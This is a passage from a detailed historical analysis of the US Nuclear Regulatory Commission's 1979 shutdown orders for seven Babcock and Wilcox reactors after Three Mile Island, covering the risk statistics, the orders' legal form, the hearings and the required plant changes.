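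A 60 per cent difference is substantial if it is real, and the numbers are just large enough to suggest that it is. If all 40 plants had the same underlying rate, we would expect the nine Babcock and Wilcox units to have about 19 of the 84 transients, but they had 27. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. The data are consistent with a true ratio between the Babcock and Wilcox rate and the rate at other plants of anywhere from barely above one to about two and a half. That range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if each vendor's plants were identical, when a few units may have had many of the transients.

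Anderson's method is also biased, probably in the opposite direction. Babcock and Wilcox plants lacked the anticipatory trips that other makes had, so a mild disturbance could shut down a Westinghouse plant and be counted, but leave Oconee running and go uncounted.

The event reports that Anderson distrusted are a poor measure of how often feedwater fails, but they can still be useful. If the same failure pushes one make of plant past its limits more often than another, the reports reflect a difference in how the plants respond, which was what concerned the NRC. It would be a mistake to present such a count as a difference in f, because the count also depends on the plant's sensitivity. The NRC based its orders on that sensitivity, not on a higher frequency of transients, so Anderson's correction does not undermine the stated reason. It does remove a supporting argument that sounds more objective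 than the engineering judgement.

### Could it have happened at another vendor's plant?

Much of what went wrong at Three Mile Island had nothing to do with who designed the reactor. A crew at any make of plant could leave auxiliary feedwater valves closed or rely on the pressurizer level. The Harvard Crimson reported that, about two weeks after the accident, NRC staff said instruments in some Westinghouse plants could also give misleading readings of the coolant level. At that point, a spokesman said the agency was not considering shutting down any plants.

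Experience abroad also showed that neither the stuck valve nor the misleading pressurizer reading was unique to Babcock and Wilcox. In August 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau 1, a Westinghouse plant in Switzerland, after its turbine had shut down, and the pressurizer level rose while the plant was losing coolant. The operators isolated the valve within minutes, and the core was unharmed.

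The NRC also examined the other vendors' reactors. It issued nine bulletins between 1 April and 26 July, with different requirements for different reactor designs. A task force reviewed the replies, and the NRC's *Task II.K* records that it found them acceptable. In early 1980 the staff published studies of feedwater transients and small breaks at Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants. The NRC ordered no comparable shutdown of either vendor's plants, which kept running while their owners answered its questions.

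That difference in treatment is defensible where the same mistake has worse consequences in one design. For example, leaving the auxiliary feedwater valves closed is more serious in a Babcock and Wilcox reactor because its once-through steam generators boil dry much sooner. A complete loss of feedwater was also much more likely to open the relief valve on a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. The difference is harder to defend for the later part of the accident. A Westinghouse plant also loses coolant if a relief valve sticks open and the crew cuts back injection because the pressurizer looks full. Better training on how to respond to a stuck-open valve was as urgent for the 31 plants of the other two makes as for the seven that shut down.

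How well the NRC aimed its shutdown therefore depends on how much the design multiplied the risk. Let k be the risk at a Babcock and Wilcox plant divided by the risk at one of the others. Of the total risk at the seven sister plants and the 31 other plants in Anderson's table, the seven account for a share of

7k / (7k + 31)

If the only difference were the 60 per cent higher transient frequency, this share would be about 27 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of the danger would have been at plants that kept running. The seven account for half of the danger when k is about 4.4, and for 69 per cent when k is 10. A value of that order is plausible, because the design both raised p_open and shortened the time the crew had to act, and the terms multiply, but nobody had measured it. The NRC had sound engineering reasons to think these reactors more sensitive, and two events in which that sensitivity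 had mattered. It had no statistically sound evidence of a higher accident rate, and could not have had any with only one core-damage accident in the whole US commercial fleet of pressurized water reactors. The NRC later tracked the problem under the title "Design Sensitivity of B&W Reactors", which accurately describes what it knew.

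## How did the NRC get from the accident to the shutdown?

In the first week of April 1979, NRC staff thought the seven reactors could safely keep running. By 25 April they had changed their minds, and within days the utilities had agreed to a shutdown. The NRC made those agreements binding with orders issued between 7 and 17 May. None of the seven had an accident in the meantime, so the change came from what the staff learned about the design and how they weighed the remaining unknowns.

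Five commissioners appointed by the President head the NRC and decide by vote. A staff of engineers, inspectors and lawyers works under them. In 1979 the commissioners were Joseph Hendrie (the chairman), Victor Gilinsky, Richard Kennedy, Peter Bradford and John Ahearne. Harold Denton ran the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which judges whether a plant is safe enough to operate.

### Instructions without a shutdown

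The NRC sent utilities the first bulletin on Sunday, 1 April. The next day the staff set up a task group under Robert Tedesco, a senior NRC engineer, to study feedwater transients. At one meeting, NRC staff explained that the bulletins were mainly meant to keep the Three Mile Island sequence from happening again soon at another Babcock and Wilcox plant. Tedesco's group, made up of branch chiefs and senior technical staff, was to consider short-term and long-term actions, first for Babcock and Wilcox plants and then for pressurized water reactors in general.

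Within a day or two of the first bulletin, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff summarised their position in the *Status Report of Previous, Current and Planned Future Staff Actions*. They had drafted a chronology of the accident, sent the bulletin and started the feedwater study. They planned to send a second bulletin "within the next day or so", with specific instructions on auxiliary feedwater, the pressurizer level, emergency cooling, the reactor coolant pumps and sealing the containment. Based on these actions, they concluded that the Babcock and Wilcox plants could keep operating "without undue risk to the public health and safety".

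Much of the work behind that conclusion had barely begun. The feedwater study was at most a few days old, and the second bulletin did not go out until 5 April. The conclusion made sense if the main problem was operator error, because the NRC could warn other crews about closed valves and misleading gauges almost at once. Such warnings reduce the risk formula's p_miss, the chance that a crew fails to stop a loss of coolant in time. They do little to change how often a feedwater transient opens the relief valve, or how long the steam generators last without water. The staff held their view for about three weeks and did not say what finding from their own study would reverse it.

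### Why instructions stopped being enough

The bulletin of 21 April was the first to go beyond procedures and checks. In it, the NRC had Babcock and Wilcox licensees change the pressure settings of the reactor trip and the relief valve so that the valve would open less often. By then the staff had shifted their attention from the errors at one plant to the features that all Babcock and Wilcox plants shared.

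Four days later, Denton's office gave the commissioners a status report and briefed them on it. The staff now said they lacked reasonable assurance that the plants could keep running without undue risk. Reasonable assurance is the NRC's test for letting a plant operate, and a plant can fail it without anyone showing that an accident is likely. The staff had identified design weaknesses and several safety functions whose reliability they could not vouch for, above all the prompt supply of auxiliary feedwater, but they had no new estimate of the accident rate. The report set out short-term changes to equipment, procedures and training that would restore the staff's confidence.

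The plants had, if anything, become a little safer since the start of April, because their crews had new instructions and their relief valves had new settings. But the staff applied much the same test twice in three weeks and reached opposite answers. The first time, they treated the feedwater study as a reason for confidence because it was under way. The second time, they had its early results, which showed how much the plants depended on equipment and operators doing the right thing within a couple of minutes. The staff could more accurately have said the first time that they had not yet found a reason to stop the plants.

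The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of scientists and other citizens critical of the industry's safety record, also pressed for a shutdown. In a short statement at the commissioners' meeting on 25 April, it called for every Babcock and Wilcox plant to shut down at once and stay shut until the accident was understood and the plant had taken all the measures needed to prevent another. This was much stricter than the staff's proposal, which would let each plant restart when it had finished a defined set of changes. The President's Commission on the accident did not report until the end of October, so a halt that lasted until the accident was understood could easily have run through the summer and into the winter.

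It is hard to tell how much public alarm contributed to the staff's change of mind. The technical reasons were enough to explain it, and the staff's list dealt with feedwater and small breaks, which were the engineering concerns. But the accident had happened less than a month earlier, and the commissioners knew that a second one at a reactor of the same make would be very hard to defend.

### Agreements first, orders later

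On 26 and 27 April, NRC staff met the utilities and discussed what each plant would change and when it would shut down. The utilities put their commitments in letters. The commissioners then asked for confirmatory orders, which make a licensee's written commitments legally binding.

The NRC could have started with orders that took effect immediately, but negotiation was probably faster. The staff had only just finished their list, and the five utilities had different auxiliary feedwater systems, so someone who knew each plant had to work out how the list applied there. The utilities had reasons to agree, because volunteering let them influence the details and timing, and they knew that refusing might bring an order on worse terms. Their commitments were formally voluntary, but the NRC could suspend their licences.

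The public saw little difference between an agreement and an order. The State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, which lists headlines from Raleigh's *News & Observer*, has one for 28 April that reads "NRG [sic] orders plant closings". The NRC did not issue its first shutdown order until nine days later. The plants did start to close straight away, though. Rancho Seco shut down on 28 April, and the next day's paper reported that Duke Power had shut down a reactor.

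By 10 May, five of the seven reactors were out of service. Ellyn Weiss, the general counsel of the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that day that only Oconee 1 and 2 were still allowed to run. Much of the shutdown came before the NRC issued its orders.

| Reactor | Position on 10 May 1979 | Date of the NRC's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rancho Seco | out of service | 7 May |
| Oconee 3 | out of service | 7 May |
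| Oconee 1 and 2 | allowed to run | 7 May |
| Crystal River 3 | out of service | 16 May |
| Davis-Besse 1 | out of service | 16 May |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | out of service | 17 May |

Some of the reactors were already idle when their orders arrived. The NRC allowed for this in a later letter, writing that it had ordered the plants "to shut down or to remain shut down". For the owner of an idle plant, the agreement meant a later restart, which was easier to accept than taking a running reactor off the grid.

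Until it issued the orders, the NRC relied on the utilities to keep their word. That period lasted nine days for Rancho Seco and, for the Arkansas unit, almost three weeks from the end of the April meetings. A utility that broke the promise in its letter during that time would not have violated a shutdown order. None did, which is unsurprising because the NRC was already drafting the orders.

### The vote of 7 May

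The commissioners met in public in Washington on the afternoon of Monday, 7 May, to consider two orders, one for Rancho Seco and one for the three Oconee units. All five approved the orders, and Samuel Chilk, the Commission's secretary, signed them the same day. He recorded the result the next day in a memorandum, *Affirmation Session 79-11* (Chilk, 1979).

The vote covered four of the seven reactors, at two sites, and the orders for the other three followed over the next ten days. Chilk described the orders as confirming agreements that the staff and the licensees had already reached on actions to make the reactor systems respond more reliably to feedwater transients. The commissioners did not choose between a shutdown and continued operation that afternoon. Each order took effect when issued and was to apply until the licensee had satisfactorily completed the actions in it.

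Bradford voted in favour but would have preferred the orders to require a further order from the commissioners before any of the plants restarted. Under the text that passed, the director of the reactor office decided on restart and only had to find that the licensee had done the work. A second vote would have made the five commissioners publicly answerable for each restart and let them ask whether more changes were needed. It would also have taken time, and the commissioners were less able than the engineers to judge whether a new trip circuit worked. The agency later imposed such a condition on Unit 1 at Three Mile Island.

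### Two Oconee reactors keep running

Unlike the other orders, the Oconee order let Units 1 and 2 keep running while Duke Power made the changes. Unit 3 was already out of service.

Duke seems to have dealt with the reactors one at a time, judging by headlines indexed by the State Library of North Carolina. On 9 May, Duke said it had adjusted and tested its units. Two days later a unit was about to resume operation, and on 12 May the company was preparing to close a second one. By 19 May, according to the indexed headlines, the NRC had approved the reactors at Oconee. The exception therefore lasted about three weeks after the first unit closed, and less for any unit that Duke shut down before the approval.

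On 10 May the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the commissioners to reconsider the order and shut down Units 1 and 2 immediately. Weiss argued that the commissioners had spared the two units because they believed closing all three would leave Duke's territory short of electricity. She called what they had been told about this "misleading and erroneous", and attached an analysis by Vince Taylor, who had concluded that there would be no genuine shortage.

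Much of this dispute turns on the reserve margin, the usual measure of how much spare generating capacity a system has:

reserve margin = (available capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

The answer depends on how large an area the calculation covers. Suppose a utility has 12,000 megawatts of capacity and a peak demand of 10,000, a margin of 20 per cent. If it loses two 850-megawatt reactors, the margin drops to 3 per cent, and one more breakdown could force it to cut off customers. If the utility belongs to a region with 36,000 megawatts of capacity and a peak demand of 30,000, the same loss lowers the region's margin from 20 per cent to 14. These are round figures for illustration, not Duke's own.

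Weiss wrote that the margin in the larger VACAR region, which takes in Virginia and the Carolinas, would be more than adequate with Oconee shut down. That margin would help Duke's customers only if the neighbouring utilities could spare the power and the transmission lines could carry it. Demand in the Carolinas is usually well below its peak in May, which helped her case, although utilities also use the spring to take other plants out for maintenance. One headline on 28 April was "Despite shutdown, Duke expects to fill demand", but only one Oconee unit was closing then, so the headline does not show that Duke could have managed without all three.

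The commissioners denied the petition on 18 May. Chilk (1979) wrote to Weiss that they had decided, "without regard for questions of power availability", that public health and safety did not require all three units to shut down immediately. The order already addressed every safety question the petition had raised, so they saw no reason to change their minds.

The letter denied that power supply had played any part in the collective decision. But according to its last paragraph, Bradford, one of the five commissioners who approved the order, believed that questions of power supply were relevant to the timing of the shutdown, "at least to his judgment". He also thought the petition was by then moot for practical purposes, which is hard to dispute because the NRC was clearing the Oconee reactors at about the same time.

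Both statements could be true. The orders confirmed what the staff and the licensees had agreed, and Duke would have had good reason to ask for a schedule that kept most of its capacity available. The need for power could therefore have influenced the orders through the agreement, even if the commissioners never discussed electricity and asked only whether the schedule was safe enough. A shortage of engineers and electricians to modify three reactors at once would also explain why Duke modified them one at a time.

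The safety argument for waiting is that the extra exposure was short. If both units ran for the full three weeks, they added 42 reactor-days, or about 0.115 reactor-years. At Anderson's rate of three feedwater transients per plant per year, the expected number in that time is about 0.35. Most such transients end harmlessly. Babcock and Wilcox reactors had been through two sequences of the Three Mile Island kind in about 36 reactor-years, or one in 18. At that rate, the chance of another at the two Oconee units was

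0.115 / 18 ≈ 0.006

or about one in 160. With the range of rates consistent with two events, the chance was anywhere from about one in 40 to one in 1,300. The new instructions and pressure settings should have reduced it further, and one of the two earlier sequences did no damage to the core.

A regulator could reasonably accept a risk of that size for three weeks. But the same calculation applies to Rancho Seco, which shared the design and also had new instructions and settings. The commissioners therefore needed a reason to stop Rancho Seco on 28 April while letting two Oconee units run until mid-May, such as a better supply of auxiliary feedwater at Oconee or extra precautions there during the work. Chilk gave Weiss no such reason in his letter. He referred her to the judgement behind the order and pointed out that her petition had not challenged it on safety grounds.

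This was a fair point about the petition, which concentrated on electricity. Weiss had expressly set aside the wider merits of the Babcock and Wilcox orders because anyone with an interest could ask for a hearing on them within twenty days. Her inference was still natural, because people will look for another explanation when a regulator stops most reactors of a type and exempts two without publishing a technical distinction.

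### Summer reserves and the cost of replacement power

Other utilities worried about their power supply for the summer. Donald Lutken, the president of Mississippi Power & Light, had sent the telegram that Senator Cochran forwarded. His company had no Babcock and Wilcox reactor, but it belonged to the same holding company as Arkansas Power & Light and shared in its power supply. Cochran wrote to the NRC three days before the first orders, so supply was already a concern while the shutdown still depended on letters rather than orders.

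According to an internal slip, NRC staff had until 18 May to prepare an answer. The NRC did not send one until August, when the problem had largely passed. It told Cochran that the last of the seven reactors had received permission to restart on 6 July, before the usual peak in electricity demand. It acknowledged that a shutdown can cause economic hardship, and said it had made every effort to avoid unnecessary delay while giving priority to health and safety.

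The reply described the outcome accurately, but nobody could have promised it in early May. The orders had no end date, and electricity demand in much of the South peaks in July and August. A few more weeks of work at several plants could have left Lutken's company and others with less reserve capacity than they had planned for. When regulators set technical conditions for restarting but no deadline, utilities also have to plan without knowing when their reactors will restart.

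The NRC did not estimate the hardship in dollars. The main cost to a utility was fuel, because it had to replace the uranium-generated electricity by burning coal or oil, or buy power from a neighbouring utility. An 833-megawatt reactor, the size of the Arkansas unit, produces about 20,000 megawatt-hours a day at full power. On the rough assumption that replacing this electricity in 1979 cost an extra $10 per megawatt-hour with coal and $25 with oil, each idle day cost the utility about $200,000 to $500,000 more.

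Replacement fuel for a unit idle for all 69 days from 28 April to 6 July would have cost about $14 million to $35 million. For all seven units, which totalled nearly 6,000 megawatts, the cost was about $1.4 million to $3.6 million a day in 1979 dollars. These estimates are probably high, because reactors seldom run at full power for months and some of the seven would have been idle for part of the time anyway. They do not include the cost of the modifications or the price a neighbouring utility might charge when power was scarce.

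The shutdown also cost some utilities more than others. A utility that depended on oil paid more for each lost day than one with spare coal plants. Duke could spread the work over three reactors and keep some of them running, while Rancho Seco's owner had only one reactor and lost all its nuclear output at once.

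## What kind of order was it, and who could contest it?

The NRC's order for Crystal River 3, like its orders for the other plants, confirmed what the utility had already promised to do and offered a hearing only afterwards.

### The Crystal River order, part by part

The NRC began with licence DPR-72, held by Florida Power and eleven co-owners, which allowed the reactor to produce up to 2,452 megawatts of heat. The order bound only those owners, in their use of that reactor.

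The order then set out findings on the sensitive features of the design, the human errors at Three Mile Island, and the bulletins that had followed. The NRC listed five short-term actions on feedwater, controls, an extra reactor trip, small-break analysis and operator training. Florida Power had agreed to them in a letter of 1 May and had written that the plant would stay shut until they were complete. The NRC concluded that the actions were necessary and that the plant should not run again without them. It did not accuse Florida Power of breaking a rule or estimate the chance of an accident.

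The findings end by stating that public health, safety and interest required the order to take effect immediately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed that statement because a licensee can normally contest an enforcement action at a public hearing before it takes effect. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) on Three Mile Island 1 later described this norm and noted that courts regard action without a prior hearing as a "drastic procedure", but that the law allows it when public health, safety or interest requires it. The agency must then lift the immediate effect once it has adequately resolved the concerns that justified it.

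The NRC also made its reasons public by placing the staff's status report of 25 April and Florida Power's letter in its Washington reading room and the Crystal River Public Library. Anyone thinking of contesting the order could compare what the staff had wanted with what the utility had offered.

The commands take up little more than a page. Florida Power had to carry out the five actions, keep the reactor shut until they were complete, and make four longer-term improvements as promptly as practicable. For the feedwater work, the NRC referred to an enclosure in the utility's letter, so the utility had in effect written that part of its own order. The reactor had been idle since 23 April, two days before the staff briefed the commissioners.

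Before Florida Power could restart, Denton had to confirm that the utility had taken the required actions, that its analyses were acceptable and that its procedures were appropriate. He could judge the quality of the work, but the order gave him no power to add conditions. At Rancho Seco, the NRC staff used six further submissions from the utility, checked the changes at the site, and audited the operators' understanding of those changes.

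The licensees and "any person whose interest may be affected" had twenty days to request a hearing. A request did not suspend the order, so the reactor would stay shut in the meantime. Florida Power had little reason to contest terms it had agreed to, so the right was mainly useful to people who thought the terms too weak.

### Why a licence makes such a halt possible

The NRC cited the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and Parts 2 and 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Part 2 covers the procedure for orders and hearings, and Part 50 covers reactor licensing. The Act requires a licence to operate a commercial reactor and allows the NRC to revoke a licence because of conditions that would have justified refusing to grant it.

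The NRC only had to find that it no longer had reasonable assurance of safety, and it did not have to sue the utilities. New knowledge about a design can therefore be enough to stop a plant that has broken no rule.

Babcock and Wilcox held no licence to operate any of the seven reactors, so an order addressed to the company could not have kept any of them shut. The NRC sent copies of the Crystal River order to the company, the chairman of the county commissioners and Florida's attorney general, but it did not require the company to do anything.

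The class-wide halt consisted of five separate orders, one for the three Oconee reactors and one for each of the other four plants. Their terms differed. Every licensed operator at Crystal River had to complete training on the vendor's simulator before restart. Rancho Seco could restart if one senior operator with that training was assigned to the control room, and its other operators had until 28 June to complete it.

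Separate orders let the NRC fit the terms to each plant, but five utilities then had to answer for work, such as the study of the integrated control system, that one company was largely doing for all of them. In early July, Ross (1979), who headed the NRC task force on the bulletins and orders, proposed discussing such shared questions with the utilities as a group in *Relative Reliability Evaluation of B&W Plant Auxiliary Feedwater Systems*. He wanted to return to the usual arrangement, in which "the regulated proposes, and the regulator disposes". He also noted that Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants had no comparable long-term orders and probably would not get any.

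### How a shutdown could be both voluntary and ordered

NRC documents describe the shutdowns sometimes as voluntary and sometimes as ordered, and both descriptions are accurate. The NRC told the utility that ran Rancho Seco that the order of 7 May had "confirmed" that it would shut the plant down on 28 April. Because the order came nine days after the shutdown, it could not have compelled it. The utility chose to stop the reactor, and the order then took away its freedom to restart it.

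The phrase "ordered shutdown" describes Crystal River poorly, since its reactor was already idle before the utility agreed to anything. The Oconee order let Duke keep two reactors running while it made the changes, so none of the five orders forced a running reactor to stop at once. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that the NRC was willing to overrule a utility than the phrase suggests. Orders that the agency issued two weeks before the accident are better evidence.

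The table compares the Babcock and Wilcox orders with three other cases from the same year.

| Case | Reactors | Legal form | Hearing required before restart? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babcock and Wilcox orders, May 1979 | 7 | Confirmatory orders | No | All cleared by 6 July 1979 |
| Earthquake orders, 13 March 1979 | 5 | Orders to show cause | No | NRC ended the orders plant by plant, the first in May 1979 |
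| Petition of 29 March 1979 | More than 40 | Request to suspend licences | Not applicable | Denied in May 1981 |
| Three Mile Island 1 | 1 | Order to stay shut pending a hearing | Yes | Lifted in May 1985 |

### Five plants and one computer code

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered the shutdown of Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia, Maine Yankee, and FitzPatrick in New York. The engineering company Stone and Webster had calculated earthquake loads on the pipes at all five reactors with the same computer code, which contained an error.

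An earthquake shakes a pipe both horizontally and vertically, and the code calculated the load from each motion separately. It then added the two with their plus and minus signs, so that they could cancel. Suppose the horizontal motion gives a load of +10 at some point on a pipe and the vertical motion gives −8, in arbitrary units. There are three ways to combine them:

- Algebraic sum: 10 − 8 = 2
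- Square root of the sum of squares: √(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8
- Absolute sum: 10 + 8 = 18

The NRC accepted the second and third methods. It accepted the first only with a far more complex analysis that follows the motions through time, because without one, you can't assume that one load will relieve the other. In this made-up example, the faulty code would underestimate the load by a factor of six or more.

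The NRC acted quickly. Beaver Valley's licensee explained the discrepancy to NRC staff at a meeting on 8 March and stopped its reactor the next day. Staff spent the following days reviewing designs and calculations at Stone and Webster's offices, and NRC reviewers found several places at Beaver Valley where the recalculated stress exceeded the limits. Denton signed the Surry orders on 13 March, five days after the meeting, whereas the first Babcock and Wilcox orders came forty days after the accident.

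Denton used an order to show cause, which is stronger than a confirmatory order and requires the licensee to explain why the NRC should not do what it proposes. Virginia Electric and Power had 48 hours from receiving the order to put Surry 1 into cold shutdown, and it had to keep Surry 2, already idle for repairs, shut down. The company could answer under oath or ask for a hearing within twenty days. If it did not answer, Denton would suspend operation without further notice. The legal authority was the same as for Crystal River, but Denton did not wait for the utility's agreement.

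The five plants could produce 4,107 megawatts, according to *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), in the Fort Myers News-Press. Denton expected local shortages and higher bills, but told reporters that the commission was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions. The commissioners took a similar position in May when they denied the Oconee petition.

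These five reactors came from three vendors, and one of the reactors, FitzPatrick, was not a pressurized water reactor. They formed a class only because of a shared calculation, and Stone and Webster's records showed which plants had used it. The NRC stopped these five before it knew how many others had the same problem. In April it asked all other power reactor licensees about similar errors, and early replies, which it described to Congressman John Dingell, showed that a number of operating plants had also used some form of algebraic summation.

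NRC staff hoped that, in the best case, Maine Yankee might restart at the end of April, but more than 200 computer runs across the plants needed detailed review. The agency ended Maine Yankee's suspension on 24 May, after 72 days. By then it had found that only two pipe supports needed work, and the utility had welded two stiffeners to the base of each. Nobody could have known in March that so little would be wrong. The code was faulty, and the only way to measure the effect on each plant was to repeat the calculations.

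### The petition to stop every pressurized water reactor

On 29 March 1979, the day after the accident, William Lochstet petitioned the NRC on behalf of the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, a group based in State College, Pennsylvania. His one-page petition asked the agency to suspend the licence of every pressurized water reactor at once. Denton (1979) later sent it to the licensees in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)*.

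Lochstet argued from the NRC's own rules, which require each plant's owner to show by calculation that its emergency cooling will keep the fuel from overheating, even if the largest pipe in the primary system breaks in two. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a much milder failure, yet fuel melted. He concluded that the calculations must be wrong and that, since every pressurized water reactor depended on such calculations, none had a valid licence.

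The NRC had accepted similar reasoning two weeks earlier, in March, when it closed five plants because of a faulty calculation. In that case its staff had found the actual error, whereas Lochstet inferred one from a result that something else could explain.

Denton (1981) gave that explanation in *Director's Decision Under 10 C.F.R. 2.206*, which denied the petition on 29 May 1981. The operators had cut back the emergency pumps, so the flow averaged only about 25 gallons a minute in the first three hours. According to an analysis by Battelle Columbus Laboratories, if they had left the pumps alone, the flow would have stayed above 800 gallons a minute and the core would have remained under water. The rules also require emergency cooling to work despite the worst single failure, but several things had gone wrong at Three Mile Island. Denton wrote that nobody could design for every combination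 of errors, because the possible combinations are unlimited.

Denton's answer refutes the claim that the calculations were invalid. It is less reassuring about the rules, because a calculation that assumes operators will leave the pumps running is of little use in predicting what happens if they turn them off. To address that problem, he relied on the NRC's work since the accident, including hundreds of further analyses and new training for crews at all makes of plant. None of that work existed when the petition arrived, so a prompt denial would have had much less support.

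The petition also shows how little a member of the public could force the NRC to do. The rule in the decision's title allows anyone to ask the agency to act against a licence, but the agency promises only to respond within a reasonable time. It acknowledged Lochstet's letter after almost eight months and decided after 26 months, and the reactors could run throughout. Lochstet's broad request for a suspension also named no condition for ending it, whereas the Babcock and Wilcox utilities knew which changes would get their plants running again.

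### A hearing after the restart: Rancho Seco

Two groups asked for a hearing on the Rancho Seco order. One was made up of Friends of the Earth, the Environmental Council of Sacramento and a ratepayers' association. The other was Gary Hursh and Richard Castro, who sat on the board of the utility that owned the plant.

On 21 June 1979 the commissioners told the agency's hearing panel to appoint a licensing board, a small tribunal that hears such cases, and gave it three questions:

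- Were the short-term actions necessary and sufficient for a safe response to feedwater transients until the long-term changes were complete?
- Should the utility have to make the long-term changes as promptly as practicable?
- Would those changes be sufficient for continued safe operation?

Opponents could therefore argue that the NRC had asked for too little, and the utility could argue that it had asked for too much, but the plant could restart before either argument was resolved. Friends of the Earth contended that at their April meetings the commissioners had promised a hearing before restart. The commissioners replied that the transcripts showed no such intention, that the law did not require it, and that "mere speculation" about what a hearing might uncover could not justify keeping the plant shut. They said they could act later if a problem emerged. The staff would brief them in public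 before the restart, but the hearing parties could not use statements from that briefing as evidence before the board.

Denton had already approved the restart when the board met the parties in Sacramento on 1 August (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Prehearing Conference* transcript, 1979). Both groups withdrew before the board heard evidence, and only the California Energy Commission, a state agency, remained to press the case. The board took over most of the groups' objections and examined 29 issues.

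The board ruled on 18 May 1981 that the short-term actions had been necessary and sufficient, and that the utility should complete the long-term ones promptly, according to Fitzgerald's report to the commissioners, *Review of ALAB-655* (1981). It found that these actions, together with other changes at the plant, including those to management and operator competence, gave reasonable assurance of continued safe operation. Nobody appealed the decision.

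A separate appeal board reviewed the decision anyway, as it did whenever a case depended on significant safety findings. In October 1981 it tentatively agreed, but asked for more information. For example, the utility was supposed to upgrade the new reactor trip to safety grade by June 1980, and the record did not show whether it had. The appeal board also pointed out that the order could cause wear. The new trip would shut the reactor down more often, which would probably start high pressure injection more often, and the injection nozzles were approaching their permitted number of uses. The licensing board had thought it could only recommend further measures, but the appeal board held that it could order them.

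The hearing was a real check on the engineering, but it came too late to affect the shutdown or the restart. Keeping the plant shut from 28 April 1979 until the licensing board's decision, 751 days later, would have cost $150 million to $375 million in replacement fuel, at the earlier rough estimate of $200,000 to $500,000 a day. The board might have decided sooner if the plant had been idle, but the history of Three Mile Island 1 gives little reason to think so.

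### A hearing before the restart: Three Mile Island 1

Three Mile Island 1 had shut down for refuelling on 15 February 1979, so it was not running when Unit 2 melted down. On 2 July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Unit 1 to stay shut until the commission had held a hearing. Its *Order and Notice of Hearing*, issued five weeks later, gave the reasons. The order repeated the five design features from the Crystal River order almost word for word and required similar changes to the plant. It also listed concerns that applied to no other reactor: contaminated water and cleanup work at Unit 2 might interfere with Unit 1, emergency plans were deficient, and Metropolitan Edison might lack the management, staff and money to run one reactor while cleaning up another.

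Those concerns justified a different procedure. An engineer can inspect a new trip circuit and confirm that it works, but whether a company is fit to run a reactor is more contested, and people living nearby had good reason to want a say. When a member of the public complained about the expected two-year delay, the NRC replied that public participation was "a vital ingredient" in the restart decision.

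The delay lasted almost six years. The case involved thirteen parties and took more than 155 days of hearings. In August 1981 the licensing board largely accepted the company's management. In December it also ruled in favour of restart on the issues of plant equipment and emergency planning, provided the company corrected various deficiencies. By then the board had reopened the hearing because operators had allegedly cheated in their licence examinations. Allegations followed that staff at Unit 2 had falsified measurements of coolant leaks before the accident, and Metropolitan Edison was convicted in the criminal case after a plea agreement.

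Most of the last three and a half years therefore went to questions about the operating company's honesty and competence, not the Babcock and Wilcox design. The full six years would overstate how long a public hearing on a shared design fault takes. But the board still took more than two years to decide the equipment questions, while Denton's office cleared the other seven reactors within about two months of the first order.

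The commissioners lifted the shutdown on 29 May 1985, with two disputes about management still unresolved. They concluded that neither was serious enough to justify keeping the order in immediate effect, and that the law therefore required them to lift it. A federal appeals court let the decision stand, in a majority opinion by Judge Stapleton, and Unit 1 restarted that October.

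## What had to change in the plants before they could restart?

The short-term actions in the NRC's orders were to train operators, make auxiliary feedwater more reliable, provide a way to control it without the integrated control system, add a reactor trip, and carry out new studies of small breaks. Before the orders arrived, the NRC had also told the utilities to change two pressure settings.

These changes left in place some of the five design features that worried the agency. A steam generator is a huge welded vessel joined to the primary piping, so nobody could enlarge or raise it in a few weeks. The integrated control system also had to stay, because the plant needed it to match feedwater to reactor power.

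| Design feature | Change before restart | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little water in the steam generators | Checks, alarms and flowmeters for auxiliary feedwater; an earlier reactor trip | The same small amount of water |
| No direct trip on a feedwater upset | Trip on loss of all main feedwater or on turbine shutdown | No direct trip on a partial loss |
| Reliance on the integrated control system | A separate way to control auxiliary feedwater | The system still controlled main feedwater |
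| Relief valve opened before the reactor tripped | New pressure settings reversed the order | The valve could still stick if it opened |
| Steam generators set low | Procedures for natural circulation, which a higher water level helps | The same height |

### Reversing the order of trip and relief valve

Relief valves at Babcock and Wilcox plants had opened often. The vendor had records of about 146 openings before the accident, or about four per reactor per year over roughly 36 reactor-years. The NRC later asked utilities for the cause of each opening and the reactor's power when it began. In at least two openings, including the one at Three Mile Island, the valve stuck open and the crew cut back injection. If the chance of this happening at each opening stayed the same, preventing nine in ten openings would cut the rate of such events from about one in 18 reactor-years to one in 180.

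On 20 April 1979 Babcock and Wilcox sent the NRC a proposal for keeping the valve shut. The agency enclosed it the next day with its bulletin, the NRC's *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979). The company had compared four options:

- Limit reactor power so that the pressure would not reach the valve's setting.
- Lower the pressure at which the reactor trips, and leave the valve alone.
- Lower the trip and also the normal operating pressure, which would cost some electrical output.
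- Lower the trip and raise the valve's setting.

It recommended the last.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relief valve opens | 2,255 psi | 2,450 psi |
| Reactor trips on high pressure | 2,355 psi | 2,300 psi |
| Which comes first as pressure rises | Valve, by 100 psi | Trip, by 150 psi |

The company considered five disturbances that had already happened at its plants and would normally open the relief valve at the old setting: a turbine shutdown, a loss of main feedwater, a loss of the electrical load, a loss of vacuum in the condenser, and the accidental closure of a main steam valve. It calculated that the new settings would keep the valve shut in all five.

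Raising the relief valve's setting alone would have been riskier. The pressurizer also has safety valves, which open at about 2,500 psi and protect the primary system from bursting. If a relief valve sticks open, operators can isolate it by closing the block valve behind it, but safety valves have no block valves. The NRC therefore told licensees that their changes must not make the safety valves open more often. Lowering the trip point helped because it stopped the reactor earlier in a pressure rise.

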